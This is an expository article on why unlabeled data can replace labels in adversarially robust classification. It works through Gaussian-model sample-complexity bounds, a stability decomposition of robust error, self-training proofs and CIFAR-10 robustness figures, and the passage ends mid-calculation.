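# Why unlabeled data can replace labels in adversarially robust learning

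## Robust error, the Gaussian model and the gap that unlabeled data is meant to close

Adversarially robust learning aims to train classifiers whose answers stay correct when someone makes small, deliberate changes to their inputs. A classifier is a function that assigns each input to a category, such as "frog" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Many classifiers that do very well on ordinary inputs misclassify copies that someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. In image recognition, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered copies adversarial examples, and have found them for image classifiers, speech recognizers, question-answering systems and malware detectors.

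The usual remedy is to train on adversarial examples, but it helps less than one might hope. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten categories. The network learned to classify the training photographs correctly even under attack. On new photographs, its accuracy was about 87% without an attack but only 47% with one. A large difference between training and test performance often points to a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in one simple model, a learner does need far more examples to become robust than to become accurate.

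Much of the cost of an example comes from its label, the correct answer that a person has to supply. Anyone can collect millions of photographs from the web, but labeling them means paying people to look at each one. If unlabeled photographs could provide the missing robustness, the shortage of labeled ones would matter much less.

### Two kinds of error

Write x for an input, a list of d numbers such as the pixel values of an image, and y for its correct label. Pairs (x, y) come from some probability distribution. The standard error of a classifier f is the probability that f mislabels an unmodified input:

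standard error = P( f(x) ≠ y ).

Robust error needs one more ingredient, a rule about which modifications count. The perturbation set B(x) contains all the modified versions of x that an adversary, meaning a hypothetical attacker, may choose. The robust error is the probability that at least one of them makes the answer wrong:

robust error = P( f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x) ).

The unmodified input belongs to its own perturbation set, so robust error is never lower than standard error. The definition keeps the label y fixed while x changes, which makes sense only if the permitted perturbations are too small to change the correct label.

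Most of the theory uses ℓ∞ perturbations. Here B(x) contains every x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each coordinate, so the adversary may change every pixel slightly. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

For each training input x, adversarial training searches B(x) for the perturbation that raises the classifier's loss the most, then updates the classifier to reduce its loss on that perturbed input. Nobody can solve this search exactly for neural networks, so practitioners approximate it with a few steps of gradient ascent.

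A labeled example is a pair (x, y), and an unlabeled example is an x from the same distribution whose y the learner never sees. Self-training is one of the oldest ways to use both. The learner trains an intermediate classifier on the labeled examples and uses its predictions on the unlabeled inputs as pseudo-labels. It then trains a final classifier on the pseudo-labeled inputs, with or without the original labeled examples.

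Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) observed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the labeled data alone often produce a classifier that is accurate but not robust, so its predictions on unmodified inputs are good enough to serve as labels for training a robust one. When the goal is plain accuracy, the same method looks a little circular, because the final classifier learns from the predictions of a classifier that was not accurate enough.

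### The Gaussian model

To count how many examples a learner needs, one needs a distribution simple enough to calculate with. Schmidt and colleagues used a mixture of two Gaussian (normal) distributions. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yμ + noise,

where μ is a fixed vector of d numbers that the learner does not know, and the noise is normal with variance σ² in each coordinate, independently. One class forms a cloud around μ, the other a cloud around −μ.

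Carmon and colleagues scale the model as follows, and the scaling carries most of the later arithmetic:

‖μ‖² = d and σ² = √(n₀d).

Here ‖μ‖ is the Euclidean length of μ. The number n₀ sets the difficulty of the problem. It is the number of labeled examples at which a simple learner gets a classifier with better-than-chance standard accuracy. The analysis assumes that ε is between 0 and ½ and that d/n₀ is very large.

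For example, let every coordinate of μ equal 1, with d = 10,000 and n₀ = 1, so that σ = 10. Each coordinate of x then has mean +1 or −1, depending on the class, and noise with standard deviation 10, so guessing the class from the sign of one coordinate succeeds about 54% of the time. Adding up all 10,000 coordinates separates the classes almost perfectly, because the signal adds up to +10,000 or −10,000 while the noise partly cancels and adds up to about 1,000.

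Suppose an adversary can move each coordinate by ε = ¼. Each push is hardly visible against noise of size 10. But the adversary can push all the coordinates in the same harmful direction, so the pushes do not cancel. They add up to 2,500, two and a half times the size of the summed noise.

### The errors of a linear classifier

The same bookkeeping works for any linear classifier. Such a classifier has a weight vector θ and answers with the sign of the weighted sum xᵀθ = x₁θ₁ + … + x_dθ_d. The answer is right when y·xᵀθ is positive. In the Gaussian model y·x has mean μ whichever class x belongs to, so y·xᵀθ is a single normal variable with mean μᵀθ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. The standard error is the chance that this variable falls below zero:

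standard error = Q( μᵀθ / (σ‖θ‖) ).

Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. It equals ½ at t = 0, about 0.16 at t = 1 and about 0.001 at t = 3. The fraction inside the brackets is the signal ratio of θ. It depends only on the direction of θ, because doubling every weight doubles both the numerator and the denominator.

For the robust error, suppose the adversary adds a vector ν whose coordinates all lie between −ε and ε. The quantity that has to stay positive becomes

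y·xᵀθ + yν₁θ₁ + … + yν_dθ_d.

The adversary wants this as low as possible. Each ν_j appears in only one term, so the adversary can treat the coordinates separately. The best choice is to move coordinate j by the full ε against the sign of yθ_j, which lowers the sum by ε|θ_j|. Over all coordinates the reduction is ε(|θ₁| + … + |θ_d|), or ε‖θ‖₁, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The reduction is the same for every x. An attack therefore amounts to raising the bar from zero to ε‖θ‖₁, and

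robust error = Q( (μᵀθ − ε‖θ‖₁) / (σ‖θ‖) ).

In the example, the classifier with θ = μ has a signal ratio of 10,000/1,000 = 10, which the adversary reduces by 2.5 to 7.5. The standard error, Q(10), and the robust error, Q(7.5), are both effectively zero.

The amount an adversary can subtract from the signal ratio depends on how the weights are spread over the coordinates. For a given length ‖θ‖, the sum ‖θ‖₁ is largest when all weights have the same magnitude, and it then equals √d·‖θ‖. The adversary can therefore subtract at most ε√d/σ, which is ε(d/n₀)^(1/4) under the scaling above. If a classifier puts all its weight on one coordinate, the adversary can subtract only ε/σ.

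Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, illustrate the difference with two problems. Both have σ = 1 and ‖μ‖ = 6, so they have the same best possible standard error, and in both the adversary has ε = 6/√d. In the first problem, μ has all its length in a single coordinate, and the adversary has little effect when d is large. In the second, μ spreads its length evenly, so each coordinate equals exactly ε. The adversary can then erase the difference between the classes, and no classifier can achieve a robust error below ½.

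The scaling of Carmon and colleagues excludes that second case, since it keeps ε below ½ while the coordinates of μ have a typical size of 1. A robust classifier therefore always exists. The choice θ = μ has a signal ratio of (d/n₀)^(1/4) and a robust error of at most Q((1 − ε)(d/n₀)^(1/4)), which is tiny when d/n₀ is large. Accuracy and robustness do not conflict here, because any θ whose signal ratio is well above ε(d/n₀)^(1/4) has both low standard error and low robust error. The only obstacle is that the learner does not know μ and has to estimate its direction from examples.

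### How many labeled examples robustness takes

The natural estimate of μ from n labeled examples is the average of y_i·x_i, which flips the examples of the negative class over and then takes the mean. It equals μ plus noise with variance σ²/n per coordinate. The squared length of that noise is about σ²d/n, to set against ‖μ‖² = d. Putting this into the definition of the signal ratio, with σ² = √(n₀d), gives approximately

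signal ratio ≈ 1 / √( n₀/n + √(n₀/d) ).

When d/n₀ is large, √(n₀/d) is small, so with n = n₀ labels the signal ratio is close to 1 and the standard error is close to 0.16. That many labels are therefore enough for a better-than-chance classifier. Carmon and colleagues prove a slightly looser bound, that the expected standard error with n₀ labels is at most 1/3.

For robustness the signal ratio has to exceed the adversary's deduction, which can be as large as ε(d/n₀)^(1/4). While n is moderate the signal ratio grows like √(n/n₀). Setting the two equal and squaring gives n of about ε²√(n₀d). To leave a margin, Carmon and colleagues ask for four times as many: with

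n ≥ 4ε²√(n₀d)

labeled examples, the expected robust error is at most 10⁻³. Both statements require ε²√(d/n₀) to be larger than some universal constant. Compared with n₀, the number of labels has gone up by a factor of 4ε²√(d/n₀), which grows without limit as the dimension grows.

The closed forms show this in the running example (d = 10,000, n₀ = 1, ε = ¼, every coordinate of μ equal to 1). The table gives typical values for the averaging classifier.

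| Labeled examples | Signal ratio | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.5% | 43% |
| 25 | 4.5 | 0.0004% | 0.7% |

With five labels, the classifier is right on more than 98% of unmodified inputs, but its robust error is still above 40%. With one label, its robust error is above ½, which is the robust error of a classifier that always answers +1. The last row corresponds to 4ε²√(n₀d) = 25. Its robust error is 0.7%, above the guaranteed 0.1%, because the guarantee only holds when ε²√(d/n₀) is larger than its value here, 6.25.

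Perhaps averaging is just a wasteful way to learn. Schmidt and colleagues ruled this out, up to a logarithmic factor, with a lower bound that covers every learning algorithm, linear or not, whatever its computing power. In the notation of Carmon and colleagues, no learner that has at most

n ≤ ε²√(n₀d) / (8 log d)

labeled examples gets an expected robust error below ½(1 − 1/d). This is practically the error of the classifier that always gives the same answer.

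The proof considers what a learner can infer about μ from the n examples. Suppose μ is drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 in each coordinate, so that ‖μ‖² is about d. Given the examples, the learner's distribution for μ is again normal, centered at a point m that is a shrunken version of the sample average. As far as the learner can tell, a new positive input comes from a normal distribution around m, and a new negative input from one of the same shape around −m. When n is small, the examples provide little information about μ, and every coordinate of m is small. If all the coordinates are below ε in absolute value, the adversary can subtract m from each positive input and add m to each negative one. Both classes then follow the same distribution, centered on zero, so no rule can tell them apart. The log d arises because the largest of d random coordinates must stay below ε.

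The adversary in this argument needs only one fixed shift per class, chosen without looking at the classifier. The same shifts work against every learning algorithm trained on those n examples.

The bound is an average over many possible vectors μ, so a learner with prior knowledge about the right μ could do better. Schmidt and colleagues name this as one way real image problems might escape the bound. The bound is also informative only in very high dimension. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 32 log d, and in the running example the lower bound is less than a tenth of one label, which rules nothing out. With n₀ = 1 and ε = ¼, it exceeds one label only when d reaches nearly four million. The theorem therefore establishes the gap for all learners as d grows, but the evidence for a gap at d = 10,000 is the table, which covers only one particular learner.

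Schmidt and colleagues set σ to a constant times d^(1/4), which holds n₀ constant. One labeled example then gives 1% standard error if the constant is small enough, but 1% robust error takes on the order of ε²√d labeled examples. They also show that one example is enough for robustness against very weak adversaries, those with ε at most ¼·d^(−1/4).

### How special the gap is

The gap depends on the distribution. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate of the input is +1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying undoes any perturbation with ε below 1, so one example is again enough. On MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits, a similar rounding step sharply reduced the number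 of examples needed for robust training. On CIFAR-10, rounding made no significant difference. On SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 photographs of house numbers, standard accuracy leveled off well before robust accuracy did as they added training data, as in the Gaussian model.

Dan and colleagues later dropped the assumptions of a random μ and a low noise level, and allowed noise of any shape and a wide range of perturbation sets. They measure difficulty by an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r, the separation between the two classes that remains after the best possible attack. The smallest achievable excess of robust error over the optimum then scales as d/n times a factor of about e^(−r²/8). Without an adversary, r becomes the ordinary signal-to-noise ratio and the same rate applies. On this account, robustness requires more data because the attack leaves the classes closer together, and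 a learner needs more examples to separate close classes equally well.

The gap also appears in newer kinds of learner. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) analyzes simplified transformers that classify a new case using a few labeled examples in their input, without further training. For a family of Gaussian mixtures, under mild conditions, robust prediction takes more of these examples than standard prediction to reach the same excess error.

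### Does the extra data have to carry labels?

All these bounds count labeled examples, and the lower bound applies to learners that have nothing else. An unlabeled input also contains information about μ, because it is either μ or −μ plus noise, although it doesn't show which. The theorem of Schmidt and colleagues therefore leaves open whether the extra data must be labeled. Suppose a learner has n₀ labeled examples, enough for a standard error below 1/3 but, in high dimension, too few for any useful robustness. If it also receives unlabeled inputs from the same mixture, can it reach a robust error of 10⁻³, and can it do so with roughly as many unlabeled inputs as it would otherwise have needed labeled ones, on the order of ε²√(n₀d)?

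Four groups, working independently, published on this in May and June 2019. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training with n₀ labels succeeds in the Gaussian model but needs a constant factor more inputs, and they applied the method to CIFAR-10 with 500,000 additional unlabeled photographs. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, proved a version that starts from a single labeled example and tested a closely related training method on images. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, bounded robust error by the sum of a term that involves labels and one that does not. They also showed that one label is enough in the Gaussian model if the learner first finds the line through μ and −μ from unlabeled inputs. Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness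 to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, worked outside the Gaussian model, with an adversary who shifts the whole data distribution and with "soft" labels that spread probability over several categories. They bounded the adversarial risk when the labeled share of the data exceeds a certain minimum.

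## Splitting robust error into a part that needs labels and a part that does not

The general argument for unlabeled data needs no Gaussian model and takes only a few lines. Suppose an adversary finds some x′ in B(x) with f(x′) ≠ y. Either f was already wrong on the unmodified x, or f was right on x and the move to x′ changed its answer. Every robust mistake therefore involves a standard mistake or a change of prediction. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

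robust error ≤ P( f(x) ≠ y ) + P( f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ in B(x) ).

The first term is the standard error. The second is the stability term, which despite its name is large when the classifier is unstable.

The stability term does not contain the label y, so one can estimate it for a given classifier from unlabeled inputs, by attacking each input and counting how often the prediction changes. For a linear classifier under ℓ∞ perturbations, this only requires checking whether xᵀθ lies within ε‖θ‖₁ of zero for each input x.

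Uesato and colleagues reach the same bound by writing robust error as standard error plus the gap between the two, and bounding the gap by what they call the smoothness loss. A few months earlier, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) had split robust error in a similar way and replaced the second part with a quantity that contains no label. They computed that quantity only on labeled images, and the groups working on unlabeled data then computed it on unlabeled images too.

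### The theorem of Zhai and colleagues

Theorem 1 of Zhai and colleagues combines the inequality with a textbook bound on standard error. Let F be the set of classifiers that the learner may choose from. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n labeled examples, every f in F satisfies

robust error ≤ stability term + training error + Rad(F) + 3√( log(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The training error is the fraction of the n unmodified labeled inputs that f gets wrong. The last term allows for the chance that these inputs happen to be unrepresentative. With 10,000 labels and δ = 0.05, it is about 0.04.

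Rad(F) is the empirical Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the classifiers in F can fit random labels. Each of the n inputs is labeled +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the classifier in F that best matches these labels is scored by the fraction it gets right minus the fraction it gets wrong. Rad(F) is the average of this score over all random labelings. It is 0 if F contains a single classifier and 1 if F can reproduce every possible labeling of the n inputs. When it is 1, the theorem gives no useful bound, because robust error never exceeds 1. For linear classifiers in d dimensions, Rad(F) falls roughly as √(d/n).

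The complexity in this bound is that of ordinary learning, without an adversary. Bounding robust error directly from labeled data would instead involve the complexity of the robust mistakes, which can be much larger. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, point to sets of classifiers with VC dimension 1 whose robust mistakes have an arbitrarily large VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which a set of classifiers can produce every possible labeling.) The split moves this difficulty into the stability term, which doesn't need labels, but does not remove it.

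### How much the sum overcounts

In this example with invented numbers, we sort 100 test inputs by whether the classifier is right on the unmodified input and whether some allowed perturbation changes its prediction.

| | Prediction stable | Prediction unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Right on x | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong on x | 5 | 15 |

The standard error is 20% and the stability term is 45%, so the inequality gives 65%. But only the 50 inputs in the top left corner survive an attack, so the robust error is 50%. The sum counts the 15 inputs that are both wrong and unstable twice. Counting them once gives an exact identity:

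robust error = standard error + P( f is right on x but unstable ),

or 20% + 30% in the example. Zhang and colleagues call the last term the boundary error, because it comes from inputs that lie on the correct side of the decision boundary but too close to it. Unlike the stability term, it involves the label.

The excess, P(wrong and unstable), is at most the standard error. If f gives two different answers within B(x), at least one of them is wrong, so every unstable input is a robust mistake. Both terms of the sum are therefore at most the robust error, and the sum is at most twice the robust error. The sum goes to zero exactly when the robust error does.

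In the Gaussian model every piece has a closed form. If s is the signal ratio and a the adversary's deduction from it, the standard and robust errors are Q(s) and Q(s − a), as before, and the stability term is Q(s − a) − Q(s + a). For the running example, the averaging classifier typically has these values:

| Labeled examples | Standard error | Right but unstable | Robust error | Stability term | Sum in the inequality |
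|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 68% | 84% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 41.1% | 42.6% | 42.6% | 44.0% |

The bound is useless with one label, but with five it is off by less than two percentage points, and nearly all of the robust error is instability. The bound is tightest when the classifier is already accurate, which is also when unlabeled data looks most promising.

### Stability alone is easy

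A classifier that always predicts +1 has a stability term of exactly zero because its prediction never changes, but in the Gaussian model it is wrong half the time. A learner that only minimizes the stability term on unlabeled data could return this classifier, since no classifier can score lower than zero.

Classifiers whose answers vary can also be stable but inaccurate. In the running example, a classifier that uses only one of the 10,000 coordinates is vulnerable to the adversary only when that coordinate lies within ¼ of zero. With noise of size 10, this happens for about 2% of inputs, yet the classifier's standard error is 46%. Reversing all of a classifier's answers also leaves its stability term exactly the same, so no number of unlabeled inputs can distinguish the two classifiers by stability. For θ = μ, the original has a robust error near zero, while the reversed classifier has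 a robust error near 100%.

Something like the collapse to a constant happens in practice, even with labels. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that small networks trained against a strong attack learned to predict the same class for every image. The same networks could learn an accurate classifier when trained without an attack.

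### When the two terms pull apart

Since the sum is only an upper bound, the classifier that minimizes it may not have the lowest robust error. Suppose classifier A is wrong on 20% of inputs and unstable on the same 20%. Its robust error is 20%, but its sum is 40%. Classifier B is wrong on 5% and unstable on a different 25%, so its robust error and its sum are both 30%. Minimizing the sum selects B, even though A has the lower robust error.

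Ashtiani and colleagues prove that even a learner with exact knowledge of both terms can't always work around this. They construct seven possible inputs, two classifiers and two distributions. Under either distribution, both classifiers have a standard error of ⅓ and a stability term of ⅓. Under the first distribution, the first classifier is unstable on the same inputs that it gets wrong, so its robust error is ⅓. The second classifier's two kinds of failure overlap only partly, so its robust error is ½. Under the second distribution, the roles are reversed. Because the four numbers are the same in both cases, the learner can't use them to tell which classifier to pick. It also needs to know the overlap, P(wrong and unstable), and measuring that takes labels.

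This problem disappears when some classifier in F has zero robust error, because both of its terms are then zero and minimizing the sum also minimizes robust error. It matters when every classifier in F has some error in at least one term. Zhang and colleagues construct an extreme case, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correct label that alternates between strips of width ε. The perfectly accurate classifier has a robust error of 100%, since every input is within ε of the next strip. The constant classifier has a robust error of 50%, the lowest possible. This example breaks the usual assumption that perturbations are too small to change the correct label, so it is weak evidence about photographs.

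For photographs, though, there is evidence of a milder conflict. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture. On unmodified images, the robust networks' accuracy was lower by an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The comparison cannot show whether more data would close that gap.

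### Where the robust error of image classifiers sits

A measurement of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network motivated Uesato and colleagues. The network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly, and 45.8% under a 20-step gradient attack with ε = 8/255. By the identity, its robust error of 54.2% is the sum of 12.7% standard error and 41.5% instability, so about three quarters of the error came from images that it classified correctly but on which an attack could change its answer.

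If anything, this understates the instability. A failed attack does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, so a stronger attack may find more errors. Any it finds add to the unstable part, because standard error is measured without an attack. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran four different attacks on a network from Madry and colleagues and lowered its measured robust accuracy to 44.0%, three percentage points below the reported figure.

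Those numbers are old, but the same subtraction works for newer networks. One of the top CIFAR-10 entries on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, has 93.7% standard and 73.7% robust accuracy and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. Bunzel gives averages over the leaderboard's models for three datasets, including ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs.

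| Classifiers | Standard error | Right but unstable | Robust error | Unstable share of robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 12.7% | 41.5% | 54.2% | 77% |
| Top entry on RobustBench, CIFAR-10 | 6.3% | 20.0% | 26.3% | 76% |
| Average of 98 models, CIFAR-10 (Bunzel) | 12.5% | 34.1% | 46.6% | 73% |
| Average of 38 models, CIFAR-100 (Bunzel) | 33.4% | 34.5% | 67.9% | 51% |
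| Average of 30 models, ImageNet, ε = 4/255 (Bunzel) | 26.9% | 26.4% | 53.3% | 50% |

Robust error on CIFAR-10 has halved since 2017, but the share of it that comes from unstable predictions has hardly changed. On the two harder datasets, ordinary mistakes account for about half of the robust error, so a perfectly stable model with the same standard error would still misclassify a quarter to a third of images.

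More inputs, labeled or not, could plausibly help a network that is stable around its training images but not around test images. A large unstable share on test images alone does not show this, since the network might be unable to be stable at all. Zhai and colleagues adversarially trained a network on all 50,000 labeled CIFAR-10 training images. It was right but unstable on only about 3% of those images, compared with 35% of test images. Its standard error rose from almost zero on the training images to 15% on the test images. So the network had learned to be stable, but mostly around its training images, and the loss of that stability on test images accounted for about two thirds of the increase in robust error.

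### How many unlabeled inputs?

The stability term in Theorem 1 is an average over the entire input distribution, but a learner has only a finite sample of inputs. The theorem does not give the number of inputs needed to estimate this average. Zhai and colleagues leave that question for general sets of classifiers to future work. *MaxMatch (2022)*, a later method for learning from partly labeled data, has a bound of the same form that uses losses measured on the labeled and unlabeled samples.

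A classifier's unstable region is the set of inputs on which some perturbation changes its answer. For a single classifier fixed in advance, the fraction of m sampled inputs that fall in this region differs from the true value by something on the order of 1/√m, whatever the dimension. But a learner chooses its classifier after looking at the sample, and may choose one that is stable on those m inputs and nowhere else, so the estimate has to be accurate for all classifiers in F at once. The number of inputs this takes depends on how varied the unstable regions of the classifiers in F are.

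Ashtiani and colleagues work this out for the case in which some classifier in F has zero robust error. Their learner discards every classifier that makes a mistake on the labeled sample and every classifier that is unstable on any input in the unlabeled sample, then returns any that remain. To bring each of the two terms below a target α, and so the robust error below 2α, it needs, up to logarithmic factors,

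- VC(F)/α labeled examples, and
- VC(unstable regions of F)/α unlabeled inputs.

Here the learner needs the same number of labels as in ordinary learning, and robustness increases only the number of unlabeled inputs it needs. However, for some sets F with VC dimension 1, the unstable regions have infinite VC dimension, and no finite unlabeled sample is always enough for a learner that must return a member of F.

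For linear classifiers under ℓ∞ perturbations, both VC dimensions are finite, but VC(F) is about the data dimension d, so this guarantee requires a number of labels proportional to d. In the Gaussian model, however, n₀ labels are enough for a better-than-chance classifier no matter how large d is. A learner can only learn from so few labels by exploiting the shape of the distribution, which the inequality does not use.

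## Self-training in the Gaussian model, step by step

Self-training exploits the shape of the distribution. In the Gaussian model, the average of y_i·x_i points roughly along μ, even when a fair number of the labels are wrong. Carmon and colleagues worked out how many labels and unlabeled inputs self-training needs.

### The procedure and its guarantee

The learner has n labeled examples and m unlabeled inputs, all drawn independently from the same mixture. It proceeds as follows.

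1. It averages y_i·x_i over the labeled examples. The result, θ_int, is the weight vector of the intermediate classifier.
2. It gives each unlabeled input x_i a pseudo-label p_i, the sign of x_iᵀθ_int.
3. It averages p_i·x_i over the unlabeled inputs. The result, θ_fin, is the weight vector of the final classifier.

The learner never perturbs an input, as it would in adversarial training, because a high enough signal ratio is enough for robustness in this model. It uses the labeled examples only in the first step. Including them in the last average would change little when m is large, and leaving them out simplifies the proof.

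Theorem 2 of Carmon and colleagues covers any learner with at least n₀ labels. If it also has

m ≥ 288ε²√(n₀d)

unlabeled inputs, the expected robust error of the final classifier is at most 10⁻³. As in the supervised case, ε²√(d/n₀) has to exceed some universal constant. The supervised guarantee asked for 4ε²√(n₀d) labeled examples, so the total number of inputs goes up by a factor of about 72. But the number of labels is now n₀, however large d becomes.

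### The proof

Write each unlabeled input as x_i = y_iμ + z_i, where the learner sees neither the true label y_i nor the noise z_i. Then

θ_fin = γμ + δ,

where γ is the average of p_i·y_i and δ is the average of p_i·z_i. The product p_i·y_i is +1 for a correct pseudo-label and −1 for a wrong one, so

γ = 1 − 2 × (fraction of wrong pseudo-labels).

Each wrong pseudo-label cancels a correct one. This shrinks the signal from μ to γμ but does not change its direction, which is all that matters for a linear classifier. A small γ is harmful only because the noise δ does not shrink too. The proof therefore has to show that γ is not too small and δ is not too large.

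**The size of γ.** With n₀ labels, the signal ratio of the intermediate classifier is close to 1 and its standard error close to 16%. The proof only needs the error to be at most ⅓, which fails with a probability that vanishes as d/n₀ grows. The unlabeled inputs are independent of θ_int, so each pseudo-label is then wrong with probability at most ⅓, independently of the others. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its mean. Here it gives

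P( wrong fraction > 5/12 ) ≤ exp( −2m(5/12 − 1/3)² ) = e^(−m/72).

In all other cases γ is at least 1 − 10/12 = 1/6.

**The size of δ.** With true labels, δ would be normal with variance σ²/m in each coordinate, as in the supervised case. Pseudo-labels complicate this because they depend on the noise. The intermediate classifier mislabels an input when the noise pushes it across the decision boundary, so p_i·z_i tends to point toward θ_int.

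Carmon and colleagues deal with this by rotating the coordinate system so that the first axis lies along θ_int. The rotation doesn't change the distribution of the noise, which has the same variance in every direction. The pseudo-label is now the sign of the first coordinate of x_i, so p_i is independent of the noise in the other d − 1 coordinates. Multiplying a normal variable with mean zero by an independent random sign does not change its distribution, so the average in each of these coordinates is exactly normal with variance σ²/m. The squares of these averages add up to about σ²(d − 1)/m.

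In the first coordinate, the proof assumes the worst about the signs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the average of p_i·z_i is at most the average of z_i², which is about σ². This contribution does not fade as m grows, but it comes from a single coordinate out of d. Allowing a factor of 2 for bad luck,

‖δ‖² ≤ 2σ²(d + m)/m

except with probability at most e^(−m/8) + e^(−(d−1)/8). The same worst-case treatment of the signs shows that |μᵀδ| is at most √2·σ‖μ‖, again except with probability e^(−m/8).

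**The signal ratio.** Call the signal ratio of the final classifier s, so that 1/s² = σ²‖θ_fin‖²/(μᵀθ_fin)². Split θ_fin into a part along μ and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part comes entirely from δ, which gives

1/s² ≤ σ²/‖μ‖² + σ²‖δ‖²/(μᵀθ_fin)².

The first term is √(n₀/d), the limit that applies even to θ = μ. For the second, the bounds on γ and μᵀδ give μᵀθ_fin ≥ d·(1/6 − √2(n₀/d)^(1/4)), in which the subtracted part is small. Substituting the bound on ‖δ‖² and σ⁴ = n₀d gives Lemma 2 of Carmon and colleagues, at the sample sizes that matter here:

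1/s² ≤ √(n₀/d) + (72n₀/m)·(1 + c(n₀/d)^(1/4)).

Here c is a constant. The 72 is 2 × 6², where the 2 comes from the allowance for unfavorable noise and the 6² comes from γ ≥ 1/6.

**The robust error.** With m = 288ε²√(n₀d), the term 72n₀/m equals √(n₀/d)/(4ε²). Since ε is at most ½, √(n₀/d) is no larger than that. The sum is therefore at most √(n₀/d)/(2ε²), apart from the vanishing correction, and s is at least √2·ε(d/n₀)^(1/4). The adversary can subtract at most ε(d/n₀)^(1/4). What remains is

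(√2 − 1)·ε(d/n₀)^(1/4) ≈ 0.41·√( ε²√(d/n₀) ),

which exceeds 3.09, the value at which Q falls to 10⁻³, once ε²√(d/n₀) is above about 56. Taking it somewhat larger leaves room for the correction and for the small probability that one of the bounds fails.

This version corrects three slips in the printed proof, none of which affects the theorem. First, the Hoeffding step bounds the chance that the fraction of wrong pseudo-labels is below 5/12, which is the likely outcome. Second, the correction term in Lemma 2 contains (n₀/d)^(−1/4), which would grow with d and make the bound useless. Third, the last step replaces the correction by a factor of 2 on the whole sum. With the algebra done correctly, that factor would leave a signal ratio of only ε(d/n₀)^(1/4), which is exactly what the adversary can remove. Keeping the correction close to 1, as Lemma 2 allows, restores the margin.

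The argument never uses the fact that the two classes are equally common, and Carmon and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any class proportions. But the argument relies on the noise being the same in all directions and on the unlabeled inputs being independent of the intermediate classifier.

### The one-label version

Uesato and colleagues analyze the same procedure with a single labeled example. Their Theorem 1 assumes ‖μ‖² = d and σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32. With high probability, the final classifier has robust error of at most 1% if m ≥ cε²√d for a universal constant c. Their appendix shows that c = 256 is enough when ε lies between ¼·d^(−1/4) and ¼, and that 100 unlabeled inputs are enough for smaller ε.

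Uesato and colleagues handle the dependence between pseudo-labels and noise differently. There are only 2^m ways to assign signs to m inputs, and for any fixed assignment the average of the signed noise is exactly normal, so they bound its length for every assignment at once. Summing the 2^m small failure probabilities adds only a few multiples of σ to the bound, which is small compared with ‖μ‖ = √d. This argument works for any intermediate classifier, whereas the rotation needs a linear one. But it also needs better pseudo-labels, and the proof assumes that more than 99% of them are correct.

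The condition on σ makes that assumption easy to satisfy. Carmon and colleagues define n₀ = σ⁴/d, so σ ≤ d^(1/4)/32 means that n₀ is at most about one millionth. One label is then at least a million times what a better-than-chance classifier needs. With d = 10⁸, ε = ¼ and the largest noise allowed, σ = 3.125, the classifier trained on one label has a signal ratio of about 975. The adversary can subtract at most 800 from that ratio, so the classifier is already robust without unlabeled data, although the theorem asks for 160,000 unlabeled inputs. At this noise level, one label stops being enough only when d reaches several hundred million. The theorem is best read as describing how the number of extra inputs grows with d, which is on the order of ε²√d, and none of these inputs needs a label.

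### A worked example

A noisier problem gives a better idea of how much data self-training needs. Let d = 10⁸, n₀ = 1 and ε = ¼, with every coordinate of μ equal to 1. Let σ = 100, which is 32 times the noise that Uesato and colleagues allow in this dimension. The best possible signal ratio is then ‖μ‖/σ = 100, and the adversary can subtract at most ε√d/σ = 25 from a classifier's signal ratio. A signal ratio of about 28.1 is therefore always enough for a robust error of 10⁻³.

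A learner with only labeled examples has 1/s² ≈ 1/10,000 + 1/n. Setting s = 28.1 gives n ≈ 860.

A self-training learner starts with one label. Its intermediate classifier has a signal ratio of 1, so about 16% of its pseudo-labels are wrong and γ is about 0.68. Replacing the cautious bounds of the proof by typical values gives

1/s² ≈ √(n₀/d) + n₀/(γ²m).

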